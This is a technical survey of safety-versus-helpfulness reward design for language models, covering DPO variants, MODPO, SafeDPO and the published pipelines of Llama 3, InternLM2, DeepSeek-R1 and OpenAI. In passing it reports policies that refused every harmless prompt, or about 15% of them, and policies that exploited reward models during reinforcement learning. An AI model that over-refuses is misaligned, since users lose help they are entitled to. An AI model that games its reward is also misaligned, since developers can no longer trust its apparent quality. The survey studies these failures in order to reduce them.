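A common remedy is to add a term to the loss that directly raises the chosen answer's log-probability, as Llama 3's DPO recipe does. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the four methods with such a term all made the chosen answers more likely. But the term can make the rejected answers more likely too. In the second row of the table, doubling the strength of the update towards the chosen answer changes its log-probability by $0.01\times(8-5)=+0.03$ instead of −0.01, and the rejected answer's by $0.01\times(10-9)=+0.01$ instead of −0.04.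 A developer who adds this term to protect good answers should therefore also track the probability of harmful ones.

Yuan and colleagues propose dividing each gradient by its own length, a method they call Normalized Preference Optimization. The change in log-probability is then $C\|G_c\|(1-\cos\theta)$ for the chosen answer and $-C\|G_r\|(1-\cos\theta)$ for the rejected one, where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients. The chosen answer's log-probability therefore can't fall, and the rejected answer's can't rise. With the numbers from the second row, the chosen answer's log-probability rises by 0.003 and the rejected answer's falls by 0.005. These changes are small because the gradients are so similar. The guarantee covers one pair and one small step, but a real batch contains many pairs whose updates affect each other.

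Their other proposal, Sparse Preference Optimization, learns which tokens distinguish the two answers and applies the loss only to those. If the answers differ in one dangerous step, training would focus on that step rather than the shared text. They present both methods as potential designs and report no benchmark results in the paper's main text.

SimPO's length averaging makes the condition easier to meet when one answer's gradient is much larger because the answer is longer. Safety pairs often contain a short refusal and a long harmful answer. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that models learn from the two answers in a safety pair to different degrees, and that this leads to overfitting. They use mutual information to adjust the strength of training on each answer separately, and report safer models with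 competitive general abilities.

Reward models also learn only from differences between paired answers, so their training is underspecified in the same way. The consequences differ because the policy trains on answers it generates rather than on the pairs, and PPO directly lowers the probability of an unsafe answer if its advantage is negative.

### A second reward as a margin

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, found a way to put a safety score and helpfulness comparisons into one DPO-style loss. Their method, multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), starts from a weighted sum. Let $r_h$ and $r_s$ be the helpfulness and safety rewards, with weights $w_h$ and $w_s$ that add up to 1. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy for the KL-penalised sum satisfies

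$$w_h r_h(x,y) + w_s r_s(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The next step is to solve for the helpfulness reward alone:

$$r_h(x,y) = \frac{1}{w_h}\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} - w_s r_s(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x)\right)$$

The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of a helpfulness choice as $\sigma(r_h(x,y_c)-r_h(x,y_r))$. The term with $Z(x)$ cancels, as in DPO. If $d$ is the implicit gap and $g_s$ the safety reward model's gap, the loss is

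$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{d}{w_h} - \frac{w_s}{w_h}\,g_s\right)$$

The safety gap appears where a margin would be. Its size depends on the weights, and it is negative whenever the more helpful answer is less safe. Unlike the margins in Llama 2 or ODPO, it doesn't represent the strength of the recorded preference.

In this example, 73% of annotators find a detailed answer more helpful than a cautious one, so the helpfulness gap is 1. The safety model scores the detailed answer −2 and the cautious one 1, a gap of −3. The table shows the margin and the best policy's implicit gap, which is $w_h\times1 + w_s\times(-3)$. The last column gives the factor by which that policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the detailed answer when $\beta=0.5$.

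| Safety weight | Margin | Best implicit gap | Odds of the detailed answer multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 7.4 |
| 0.25 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −3 | −1 | 0.14 |
| 0.75 | −9 | −2 | 0.018 |

With equal weights, an implicit gap of −1 makes the term inside the sigmoid $-1/0.5+3=1$, which gives the correct 73%. The policy can therefore favour the cautious answer even though most of its training comparisons favour the detailed one.

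This works only if the data contain disagreement. When a pair records the detailed answer as chosen, the loss always pushes towards that answer, and the margin only weakens the push. With equal weights and an implicit gap of 0, the margin reduces the push from 0.5 to 0.047. The policy moves towards the cautious answer because some annotators chose it, and on those labels the push is 0.953. If every annotator preferred the detailed answer, the implicit gap would slowly keep growing despite the safety score. A model with enough capacity to memorise individual labels could have the same problem.

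The scale of the safety scores matters, as in any weighted sum. Doubling the safety scores would change the safety gap from −3 to −6 and, with equal weights, the best implicit gap from −1 to −2.5.

MODPO also works without helpfulness data. Zhou and colleagues note that a developer can supply random preference labels as a dummy goal. If the labels are split evenly, the loss is lowest when the term inside the sigmoid is zero, which happens at $d=w_s g_s$. The implicit gap then matches the reward model's weighted gap, so MODPO serves the same purpose as RPO.

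### How MODPO compares with reinforcement learning

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate helpfulness and harmlessness preferences for answers to hostile prompts. They trained a safety reward model once, then trained one language model for each of several weights. In a controlled version of the test, they used two existing reward models both to generate the preferences and to score the results.

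MODPO traded off helpfulness and harmlessness at least as well as reinforcement learning on a weighted sum of rewards. It usually did better on helpfulness, while reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because refusing is an easy way to be harmless and can be learned without much exploration. With the stronger KL penalty, MODPO's advantage grew, but its policies also moved somewhat further from the starting model.

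MODPO consistently did better than two simpler uses of DPO. One mixed the two sets of preferences and weighted their DPO losses. The other trained a separate DPO model on each set and averaged the two models' parameters. Mixing the losses means training on two noisy sets of labels at once, and the labels can conflict on the same pair. MODPO includes one goal through a margin, which comes from a reward model that has already averaged out some of that noise.

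MODPO also took less compute than reinforcement learning. Training one safety model took 4.0 GPU hours instead of 13.8, because MODPO has no value model and doesn't generate answers during training. The saving grows when a developer wants models for several weightings of safety and helpfulness, since the safety reward model needs training only once.

Results were similar in a version that used the dataset's real human labels, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judging helpfulness and harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues used no human judges, and they acknowledge that people's preferences may not combine as a weighted sum. MODPO changes how a developer optimises the sum but keeps its limitations, such as that it may not favour a compromise.

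### Safety labels that reorder pairs

SafeDPO needs neither a reward model nor a cost model. Its data contain a helpfulness preference for each pair and a label for each answer that marks it as safe or unsafe. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, developed it at LG AI Research as a simpler alternative to methods such as Safe RLHF, which need extra networks or several stages of training. As *BSO* (2026) explains, it swaps the chosen and rejected answers whenever the chosen one is unsafe and the rejected one is safe. It then applies the DPO loss, with a margin $\Delta$ on pairs that contain one safe and one unsafe answer:

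| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | Chosen after reordering | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | More helpful | 0 |
| Safe | Unsafe | More helpful | $\Delta$ |
| Unsafe | Safe | Less helpful | $\Delta$ |

For a pair with an implicit reward gap of 0, a margin of 2 would raise the weight on the gradient towards the safe answer from 0.5 to 0.88.

SafeDPO's rule always ranks a safe answer above an unsafe one, and helpfulness decides only between answers with the same safety label. MODPO, by contrast, would let a very helpful answer outweigh a slight loss of safety. Meta did something similar to SafeDPO with Llama 2's safety data, but it left out pairs with an unsafe chosen answer and a safe rejected one, whereas SafeDPO reverses them.

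Reordering can't help when both answers are unsafe, which was common in Llama 2's safety data. If such a pair kept its helpfulness label in training, the loss would favour the more helpful of two harmful answers. Together with entanglement, this could make a harmful answer more likely, so developers who use reordering should consider removing these pairs.

A hard constraint that forbids every unsafe answer justifies the reordering. *SafeDPO* shows that, under mild assumptions, the best policy under this constraint has a known formula, and that an equivalent objective allows direct training on pairs. The best policy gives unsafe answers zero probability and safe answers probability in proportion to $\pi_{\text{ref}}e^{r/\beta}$. This constraint is stricter than the average limit in Safe RLHF, which allows many mild answers to offset a harmful one.

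The same reasoning shows why the margin is optional. A policy that never gives unsafe answers has an infinite gap in implicit reward between safe and unsafe ones, and the DPO loss with consistent labels already pushes towards that gap without a margin. Adding a margin only makes the push stronger. *BSO* therefore calls it a heuristic that doesn't follow from the objective.

Kim and colleagues evaluated SafeDPO on the PKU-SafeRLHF-30K dataset and on XSTest. They report that almost 100% of answers were safe, but acknowledge that strict safety made the model more conservative. This is predictable, since SafeDPO ranks a refusal above any answer labelled unsafe, however useful the answer or mild the risk. The safety labels therefore have to be accurate. If an annotator wrongly marks a good chemistry explanation as unsafe, SafeDPO reverses the pair and then uses the margin to train the model more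 strongly towards the worse answer.

Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization (BFPO) also combines helpfulness preferences and safety labels in a single supervised loss, but uses the labels to set how far apart the two answers should be. This makes it closer to matching a target gap than to SafeDPO's reordering. A finite target would keep the gap from growing without limit, but would also leave some probability on unsafe answers. The developer has to decide how large a gap the safety labels should set.

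### Adaptive margins in recent tests

Recent methods adjust training to the gaps that the model produces. Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *RMO*, change three parts of DPO training. They remove pairs whose gap is negative at the start and gets worse after a trial run on the full dataset, since these labels are probably wrong. They arrange the remaining pairs so that each batch contains a wide range of gaps. Finally, they add a term to the loss that widens the gaps below the median:

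$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{extra}} = \lambda\,\sigma\left(\frac{\tilde\delta-\delta}{a}\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, $\tilde\delta$ is its median over all pairs, and $\lambda$ and $a$ are constants. The extra push is strongest for pairs near the median and almost disappears for pairs far below it, where DPO's own weight tends to be large. As training widens the gaps, the target median rises too, so about half the pairs are always below it.

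RMO improved the length-adjusted win rate of models with 1 to 3 billion parameters by 3.4% on average and the raw win rate by 5.2%. Ru and colleagues report that every component contributed. Their main dataset had only 10,000 of Anthropic's dialogues, a fifth of which they set aside for the initial fine-tuning.

Some details of the method are doubtful. Ru and colleagues say they also thin out pairs with small gaps, and they give the chance of keeping a pair as $0.5\,[1-\tanh((|\delta|-t)/s)]$. But with $t=2$ and $s=1$, this formula keeps 98% of the pairs with a gap of 0 and only 2% of those with a gap of 4. That is the reverse of their stated aim, so the printed formula probably has a sign error. They also support wider gaps by citing Razin and colleagues' result that a policy learns slowly when the reward model gives its answers nearly equal scores. That result concerns a policy trained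 on a reward model's scores, and DPO trains no further policy on the implicit rewards, so the argument doesn't carry over directly.

ODPO's general finding that margins based on scores improve on plain DPO has the best independent support. In their 2025 experiments on comparing preference strengths, Chittepu and colleagues used a different model and different data, and models trained with the scores themselves as margins also beat plain DPO. The evidence for the adaptive margins in those experiments, like that for RMO, comes only from the method's developers.

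Meng and colleagues removed SimPO's margin in two settings, and results worsened clearly in one and slightly in the other. None of these tests of constant or adaptive margins measured whether the trained model refused harmful requests more reliably or harmless ones less often. ODPO's toxicity experiment comes closest, and in it ODPO's advantage over DPO shrank as the number of preference pairs grew.

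## Published pipelines that state how rewards are formed

Five published pipelines show how developers of large chat models have formed their rewards. Meta used a single reward score for Llama 3. InternLM2's developers also used one reward model, but gave it different instructions for different types of prompt. DeepSeek trained two reward models for DeepSeek-R1 and assigned each general prompt to one of them. OpenAI added a safety score to a helpfulness score in one method, and multiplied the two in the method it later used for GPT-5.

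### One score for everything in Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes one reward model "covering different capabilities", so the pipeline needs no rule for combining scores from separate models. The reward model started from the pretrained model and was trained on human comparisons of responses. About 82% of the comparisons came from general English conversations, and the rest covered coding, other languages, and reasoning and tool use.

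For some prompts, annotators also edited the chosen answer to improve it. The reward model then learned to rank the edited answer above the chosen one, and the chosen one above the rejected one. This ranking gives some information about preference strength even without a grade, because the gap between the edited and rejected answers must be the largest of the three pairwise gaps.

For Llama 3, Meta kept Llama 2's loss but removed the margin. It trained only on pairs in which annotators had rated the chosen answer "significantly better" or "better", and discarded the two lower grades. Preference strength therefore still affected training, because this filtering is equivalent to a loss weight of 1 for the top two grades and 0 for the others.

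Meta says it removed the margin because it saw "diminishing improvements after data scaling", which probably means that the margin helped less as the preference data grew. That fits Llama 2's results, where the margin had raised average accuracy by only about half a point. It is also plausible in theory. Grades add information that the choices alone don't provide when there are few comparisons, but as comparisons increase, the reward model can learn more about the size of a gap from how consistently annotators choose one kind of answer over another.

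Meta gives no figures for how much the margin helped or for the amount of data at which the improvement faded. The filter may also have contributed to the fading. Under Llama 2's larger margin schedule, the two grades Meta kept would have had margins of 3 and 2, so the margins would have varied less than when the data included near-ties, which had a margin of 0. A developer who has little data or keeps near-ties can't conclude from Llama 3 that a margin is useless. Meta's reason for removing the margin also doesn't imply that it did harm.

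Llama 3's training made little use of the size of the reward model's scores, so wider gaps between scores had little value unless they improved the ranking of answers. For each prompt, Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 answers and used the reward model to pick the best one for fine-tuning. Meta also treated a score in the top quarter as one sign of a high-quality example.

After fine-tuning on the selected answers, Meta trained the policy with DPO, mostly on the newest comparisons. It had also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and did better, especially at following precise instructions. Meta repeated the whole cycle six times. Its DPO loss has an extra term that raises the probability of the chosen answer:

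$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - 0.2\,\log\pi_\theta(y_c|x)$$

The effect of the coefficient depends on whether the extra term sums or averages the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. With Meta's $\beta$ of 0.1 and an implicit reward gap of 0, DPO alone pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up with a strength of 0.05. If the extra term is a sum, it adds 0.2, making the push five times as strong. If it is an average over 284 tokens, the average answer length in Llama 3's preference data, it adds about 0.0007.

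Meta also excluded formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a message, from the DPO loss. When the loss included them, the model sometimes repeated itself at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. Meta suspects this happened because the chosen and rejected answers share these tokens, so the loss pushes their likelihood up and down at the same time.

### Safety through the training data

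Meta added safety measures to Llama 3 during post-training, but its reward has no separate safety score, so the balance between safety and helpfulness has to come from the training examples and their proportions. A small share of safety data can upset that balance. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI trained one reward model on helpfulness comparisons and human safety comparisons. The safety comparisons made up only about 1% of the data, yet the first policy trained against that reward model refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation set.

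Mu and colleagues' earlier policy refused everything, which they traced to a shortage of bad refusals in the reward model's training data. Annotators had rated four answers to each prompt, but only a third of the harmless prompts had a refusal among the low-rated answers. The data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and the reward model gave refusals of harmless requests almost the same score as helpful answers. To fix this, the researchers replaced one answer to every harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. The new policy still refused about 15% of harmless prompts.

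The error was in the data, so this doesn't show that a single reward model must fail. A separate safety model trained on the same comparisons would probably have learned to favour refusals too. But a separate score would have made the error easier to contain, because the developer could have lowered its weight or applied it to fewer prompts without retraining the reward model.

### One reward model with different instructions

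InternLM2's developers wanted one reward model to apply several standards. According to the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), training with several reward models, as Meta did for Llama 2, takes more compute and time. PPO already requires four models (the policy, reference, value and reward models), which were all the same size for InternLM2, and a second reward model would have added a fifth.

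The single reward model reads a system prompt, a short instruction placed before the conversation, that depends on the domain. If $c(x)$ is the system prompt for the domain of prompt $x$, the reward is

$$R = r\big(c(x),\, x,\, y\big)$$

Only the reward model receives this instruction. Its training data contained up to 2.4 million preference pairs, covering conversation, writing, summaries, code, mathematics and other tasks. Like a gate, it applies one standard to each answer. A developer could score the same answer under two instructions, but that would need a second pass through the model and a rule for combining the scores.

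The developers tested the instructions by training a 7-billion-parameter reward model with and without them. The figures are the percentage of pairs ordered correctly:

| Test set | Without instructions | With instructions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness, base | 73.3 | 75.1 | 1.8 |
| Anthropic helpfulness, online | 64.5 | 67.0 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic harmlessness, base | 72.5 | 73.2 | 0.7 |
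| OpenAI summaries | 68.3 | 75.4 | 7.1 |
| Reddit replies (SHP) | 69.2 | 75.8 | 6.5 |
| Mathematics (PRM800K) | 72.1 | 77.2 | 5.1 |

Harmlessness gained the least from instructions, because a hostile request usually makes it clear without them that safety matters. It is harder to infer from a prompt what makes a good summary or a popular Reddit reply. The comparison suggests that this reward model had little trouble learning harmlessness alongside everything else, even without instructions. The developers didn't train separate safety and helpfulness models, so the comparison doesn't show how those would have done.

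The loss also differs from Llama 2's. Where a margin makes training continue on pairs that the reward model already orders correctly, InternLM2's focal ranking loss makes it fade sooner. If $P=\sigma(d)$ is the predicted probability of the recorded choice, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big(1-2\max(0,\,P-\tfrac12)\big)^2\log P$$

The first factor is 1 when the model orders the pair wrongly and shrinks towards 0 as a correct prediction becomes more confident. The developers wanted to keep the reward model from overfitting to a large number of easy pairs. The pushes below follow from the formulas:

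| Reward gap | Plain loss | Margin 1 | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.731 |
| 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.622 | 0.552 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.210 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.119 | 0.001 |

The focal loss has a larger gradient than the plain loss on pairs that the model barely gets right, but its gradient is close to zero at a gap of 3. It also produces smaller gaps on pairs that annotators disagree on. If 90% of annotators prefer A and 10% prefer B, the gap settles at about 1.39, compared with 2.20 for the plain loss and 3.10 with a margin of 1. Treating 1.39 as log-odds would give an 80% preference for A instead of the true 90%.

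A second term in the loss keeps the scores between −5 and 5:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{penalty}} = -\log(r+5)-\log(5-r)$$

With a weight of 0.02, this penalty barely affects a score of 2 but grows without limit as a score approaches either end of the allowed range. It is lowest at a score of 0, so it also fixes the scores' otherwise arbitrary zero point. The developers added it so that they wouldn't have to adjust PPO's settings whenever a new reward model had a different range. Llama 2's whitening served a similar purpose but was applied after scoring, whereas this penalty is applied during reward model training.

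The policy still found ways to exploit the reward model's scores. InternLM2's developers ran three rounds of PPO and checked for exploits after each. They then built preference pairs that ranked answers from early and late in the round against each other. Adding 20 to 100 of these pairs was enough to largely prevent a given exploit. Because so few pairs can change the reward model's behaviour, a fix for one standard might also affect another. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* gives no separate figures for that risk.

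### Two reward models, one for each prompt

DeepSeek trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, as it explains in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length before it gives a final answer, and the two scorers read different parts of its output:

| | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 66,000 pairs of answers | Answers to 106,000 prompts |
| Labels | Which answer is better | Safe or unsafe |
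| Text it scores | The final answer only | The reasoning and the final answer |

An earlier DeepSeek model, DeepSeek-V3, supplied the helpfulness labels. It judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order because AI judges can favour a position. DeepSeek averaged the four judgements and, like Meta, removed near-ties, keeping a pair only if the answers' scores differed by more than 1. It also kept the chosen and rejected answers similar in length across the dataset, so that the reward model couldn't learn to favour length.

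DeepSeek uses these models only for general prompts. For mathematics, coding and logic, a program checks the answer, because DeepSeek found that policies learn to exploit learned reward models during large-scale reinforcement learning. The full reward for a batch of prompts is

$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}$$

DeepSeek's reward has three terms. The first is an accuracy reward plus a format reward. The second is the reward model's score plus a format reward. The third is the share of words in the reasoning that are in the intended language. DeepSeek added the third term because the model tended to mix languages, and kept it even though it slightly lowered performance.

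The formula looks like a sum of competing goals, but a single answer gets only the terms that apply to its prompt:

| Prompt | Reward |
|---|---|
| Mathematics, coding or logic | Accuracy + format + language |
| General, from the helpfulness dataset | Helpfulness score + format + language |
| General, from the safety dataset | Safety score + format + language |

DeepSeek's pipeline never combines safety and helpfulness scores in one reward. It works like Llama 2's gate, but without the condition that switched to the safety score when an answer to an untagged prompt looked unsafe. As a result, the safety model doesn't score harmful answers to prompts from the helpfulness dataset. When a prompt in the safety dataset is harmless, a flat refusal can earn as high a safety score as a useful answer.

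Within the safety dataset, the smaller rewards can have a disproportionate effect because DeepSeek trains with GRPO, whose normalisation enlarges small differences. Suppose four answers to a hostile prompt all score 0.99 for safety and have the correct format, but their language rewards are 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.9. Their advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1, so the update depends entirely on how much each answer mixed languages.

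DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking. This limit restrains the policy without changing how the scores are combined, but it also reduces how much the policy can learn from either score. The published account includes no comparison between assigning each prompt to one scorer and adding or multiplying both scores, though an ablation at OpenAI gives some indirect evidence.

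### Adding rule scores to a helpfulness score

Mu and colleagues started from a reward model trained only on helpfulness and added a score for following written safety rules. They first sorted prompts by the response that OpenAI's policy called for: a brief refusal for malware requests, an empathetic refusal for requests about methods of self-harm, and a full answer for requests to translate or classify offensive text.

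They then broke good behaviour down into yes-or-no statements, such as that a response contains a short apology, criticises the user or provides what the user asked for. A language model reads each response and estimates the probability that each statement is true. If $\phi_i$ are these probabilities and related features, the reward is

$$R(x,y) = R_{\text{helpful}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

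The method uses 18 to 23 features, depending on the kind of response the prompt calls for. Some combine several statements into a class, such as an ideal refusal or an answer with forbidden content. Sparrow's rule model also estimated rule violations, but it learned to do so from more than 14,000 conversations that people had annotated. For the new method, OpenAI's researchers labelled only 518 responses by hand and used them to improve the grading model's instructions.

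The weights $w_i$ come from training, which addresses the problem of adding scores with different scales. The researchers generated four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts, typically one ideal, two flawed and one unacceptable. The written rules determine their order. For a better response $a$ and a worse response $b$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; 1 - (R_a - R_b)\big)$$

This hinge loss has a margin of 1 for every pair. Unlike Llama 2's loss, it has zero gradient once the gap reaches 1, so training doesn't keep widening the gap. $R_a$ and $R_b$ include the helpfulness score, which stays fixed during this step, so training makes the rule score just large enough to correct the helpfulness model's mistakes.

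Suppose the helpfulness model gives malware instructions a score of 2 and a short refusal 0.5. If the rules add 1 to the refusal and subtract 1 from the instructions, the refusal totals 1.5 and the instructions 1. The refusal now ranks higher, but the gap is only 0.5, so the loss is 0.5. Increasing both adjustments to 1.25 widens the gap to 1 and brings the loss to zero. If the helpfulness model were replaced by one with scores twice as large, refitting would give the rules more weight. Refitting takes a few minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts for each type of response were enough for accurate weights.

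The researchers also tried setting the weights by hand, from 1 for an ideal response to −1 for forbidden content, and then multiplying them all by ten. With the larger weights, the totals in the malware example would be 10.5 and −8, a gap of 18.5. The helpfulness score has less influence on the result when the rule scores are larger. Policies trained with hand-set weights generally refused more harmless prompts than those trained with fitted weights, though some were safer.

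Because the reward is a sum, a high enough helpfulness score can outweigh the rules. The fitting step makes this unlikely for responses similar to the generated ones, but during training the policy may find other responses where it happens.

Mu and colleagues compared three policies. One trained on helpfulness alone, one added the corrected human safety comparisons, and one used the rules. Members of the team who didn't know which model had written each response judged them for 353 prompts. Automated classifiers also checked responses to 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. All figures are percentages:

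| Training | Safe (human judges) | Harmless prompts not refused (human judges) | WildChat: safe (Llama Guard 2) | WildChat: safe (OpenAI's rules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 85.7 | 69.3 |
| Human safety data | 100.0 | 84.7 | 98.8 | 99.8 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 95.2 | 96.0 |

The rules avoided most of the unnecessary refusals caused by the human data, but they didn't match its safety. On the WildChat prompts, Llama Guard 2 found unsafe content in 4.8% of the responses from the policy trained with rules and 1.2% of those from the policy trained with human data. The researchers emphasise a combined F1 score, which was 97.1 for the rules, 91.7 for the human data and 95.8 for helpfulness alone. F1 gives equal weight to unsafe responses and unnecessary refusals, so a developer who considers unsafe responses much worse could prefer the human data. The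 rules' lead over helpfulness alone is also small compared with the standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8.

The human data were a strong baseline because the annotators had several months of experience with similar prompts and the researchers had already repaired the missing refusals. Still, a different mix of comparisons might have reduced unnecessary refusals further. The rules could also correct an existing reward model. Adding them to the model trained on human safety data reduced unnecessary refusals by 16% compared with using that model alone.

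One OpenAI ablation helps compare adding scores with using one at a time. The researchers removed the helpfulness score from safety-related prompts only, leaving just the rules to score those prompts. Unnecessary refusals increased slightly. This setup resembles DeepSeek's method, but OpenAI's rules already penalised refusals of harmless prompts, whereas DeepSeek's safety model learned only to separate safe from unsafe answers. Removing the helpfulness score might therefore have a larger effect with a scorer like DeepSeek's.

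The method needs an accurate grader. On the hand-labelled responses, average accuracy was 93.6% for the largest grading model and 74.8% for the next largest. The method also needs the right label for each prompt. Automatic and human labels agreed on 85% to 96% of prompts, depending on the type. When a harmless prompt gets the wrong label, the reward trains the model to refuse it.

### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

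Prompts are hardest to label when the same information can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a technical question about igniting pyrotechnics from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered the question in full but refused a more suspicious-sounding version that asked for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI used a method it called safe-completions, which shifted the focus of safety training from the user's apparent intent to the content of the answer.

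Training begins with examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests safe alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each final answer for safety, $s$, and helpfulness, $h$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

$$R = s \times h$$

The safety score is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or clear violation, and between 0 and 1 for a milder one. The helpfulness score is high if the answer does what the user asked, or if it supports the user's wider goals through useful alternatives or a well-explained refusal. Supporting those wider goals lets the model earn a reward when a direct answer would be unsafe.

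Four made-up answers to a risky request show the effect. The last two columns give the reward under an equal-weight average and under the safety score alone, as for a prompt in DeepSeek's safety dataset:

| Answer | $s$ | $h$ | Product | Average | Safety only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| Full answer with a borderline detail | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.7 |
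| General guidance and alternatives | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| Refusal without explanation | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1.0 |

On the safety score alone, the bare refusal does as well as the useful guidance. The product of the two scores is much higher for the guidance than for the refusal or the full instructions, but it is highest for the answer with a borderline detail. Yuan and colleagues say they aim to maximise helpfulness "while strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints". Multiplying the scores doesn't enforce that, because a large enough gain in helpfulness can outweigh a mild violation. The guidance would get the highest reward only if the borderline answer's safety score were below 0.6, so the outcome depends on how severely the safety scorer grades small violations.

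OpenAI tested the method by training two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with conventional refusal training and the other with safe-completion training. Both had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other post-training data. Each version gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. A reasoning model judged whether each answer was safe and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

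Safe-completion training made answers safer on prompts whose purpose was unclear and left safety about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and unclear prompts, and by more than a point on malicious ones. Safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illegal activity. However, a larger share of unsafe answers had low or negligible potential for harm. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, safe-completion training raised helpfulness by about half a point and left safety about the same.

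The large gain on malicious prompts is partly due to the rating scale. A bare refusal gets 1, safety advice 2 and concrete alternatives 3, so the scale gives higher scores to the behaviour that training rewarded. The helpfulness average covers only safe answers, so the prompts it covers can differ between versions.

Human reviewers provide a more independent check. They compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity without seeing OpenAI's policy. Each comparison had three to five reviewers:

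| Measure | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe or borderline safe | 87% | 90% |
| Answer judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |

The reviewers also rated a third fewer answers as clearly unsafe after safe-completion training. When they considered safety and helpfulness together, they usually preferred the safe-completion model's answers. The helpfulness gain is therefore probably not just a product of the rating scale.

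OpenAI also compared o3 with the reasoning version of GPT-5, which was 9 percentage points safer on prompts with an unclear purpose and 10 points safer on malicious ones. This comparison is weaker evidence for the method because the two models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability.

Even the controlled comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the two scores, because safe-completion training also changed the example answers and its helpfulness score rewarded useful alternatives. A weighted sum of the same scores might have produced a similar improvement, since in the example above it also ranks the guidance well ahead of the bare refusal. To test the multiplication, OpenAI would have to keep the examples and both scorers the same and change only how the scores are combined.

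## What model reports disclose and what they leave out

The table below compares 12 published accounts of reward design. Besides the pipelines already described, it covers DeepSeek-V3 and four models from 2026: *GLM-5* from Z.ai, *Kimi K2.5* from Moonshot AI, *Step 3.5 Flash* from StepFun, and *DeepSeek-V4*. The experiment in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* has its own row, but that experiment doesn't show how Alibaba trained its main Qwen3 models.

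Several newer models use a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in text before it judges an answer, often using a rubric (a written list of criteria). "Not stated" means the developer's description of the reward doesn't contain the answer to the question.

| Account | Separate safety score | What produces the scores | Combination rule | Preference strength | Tests of the reward design |
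|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | Yes | Two trained reward models | Gate, threshold 0.15 | Margin set by grade | Margin, auxiliary safety loss |
| Llama 3 (2024) | No | One trained reward model | None needed | Top two grades only | No figures for dropping the margin |
| InternLM2 (2024) | No | One trained reward model | Instruction chosen by domain | Not in the loss | Instructions |
| OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024) | Yes | Trained helpfulness model, prompted judge for rules | Sum with fitted weights | Same margin for every pair | Several |
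| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Not stated | Rules, trained reward model, the model's own votes | Not stated | Not stated | Accuracy of the votes |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Yes | Two trained reward models, rules | One scorer per prompt, plus format and language | Near-ties removed | Language reward |
| OpenAI's safe-completions (2025) | Yes | Safety and helpfulness scorers | Product | Not stated | Whole method only |
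| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | Yes | Safety classifier, trained helpfulness model | Caps of −10 and −5 | Not stated | Safety only against hybrid |
| *GLM-5* | Not stated | Rules, reward models, generative reward models | "Blending", no formula | Not stated | Not stated |
| *Kimi K2.5* | Not stated | Rules, generative reward models | Formula for length only | Not stated | Length rule |
| *Step 3.5 Flash* | Not stated | Rules, model-based checkers, generative reward model trained on pairs | Win rate, or zero for certain faults | Not stated | Checkers, check on the judge's reasoning |
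| *DeepSeek-V4* | Not stated | Rules, the policy as judge | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

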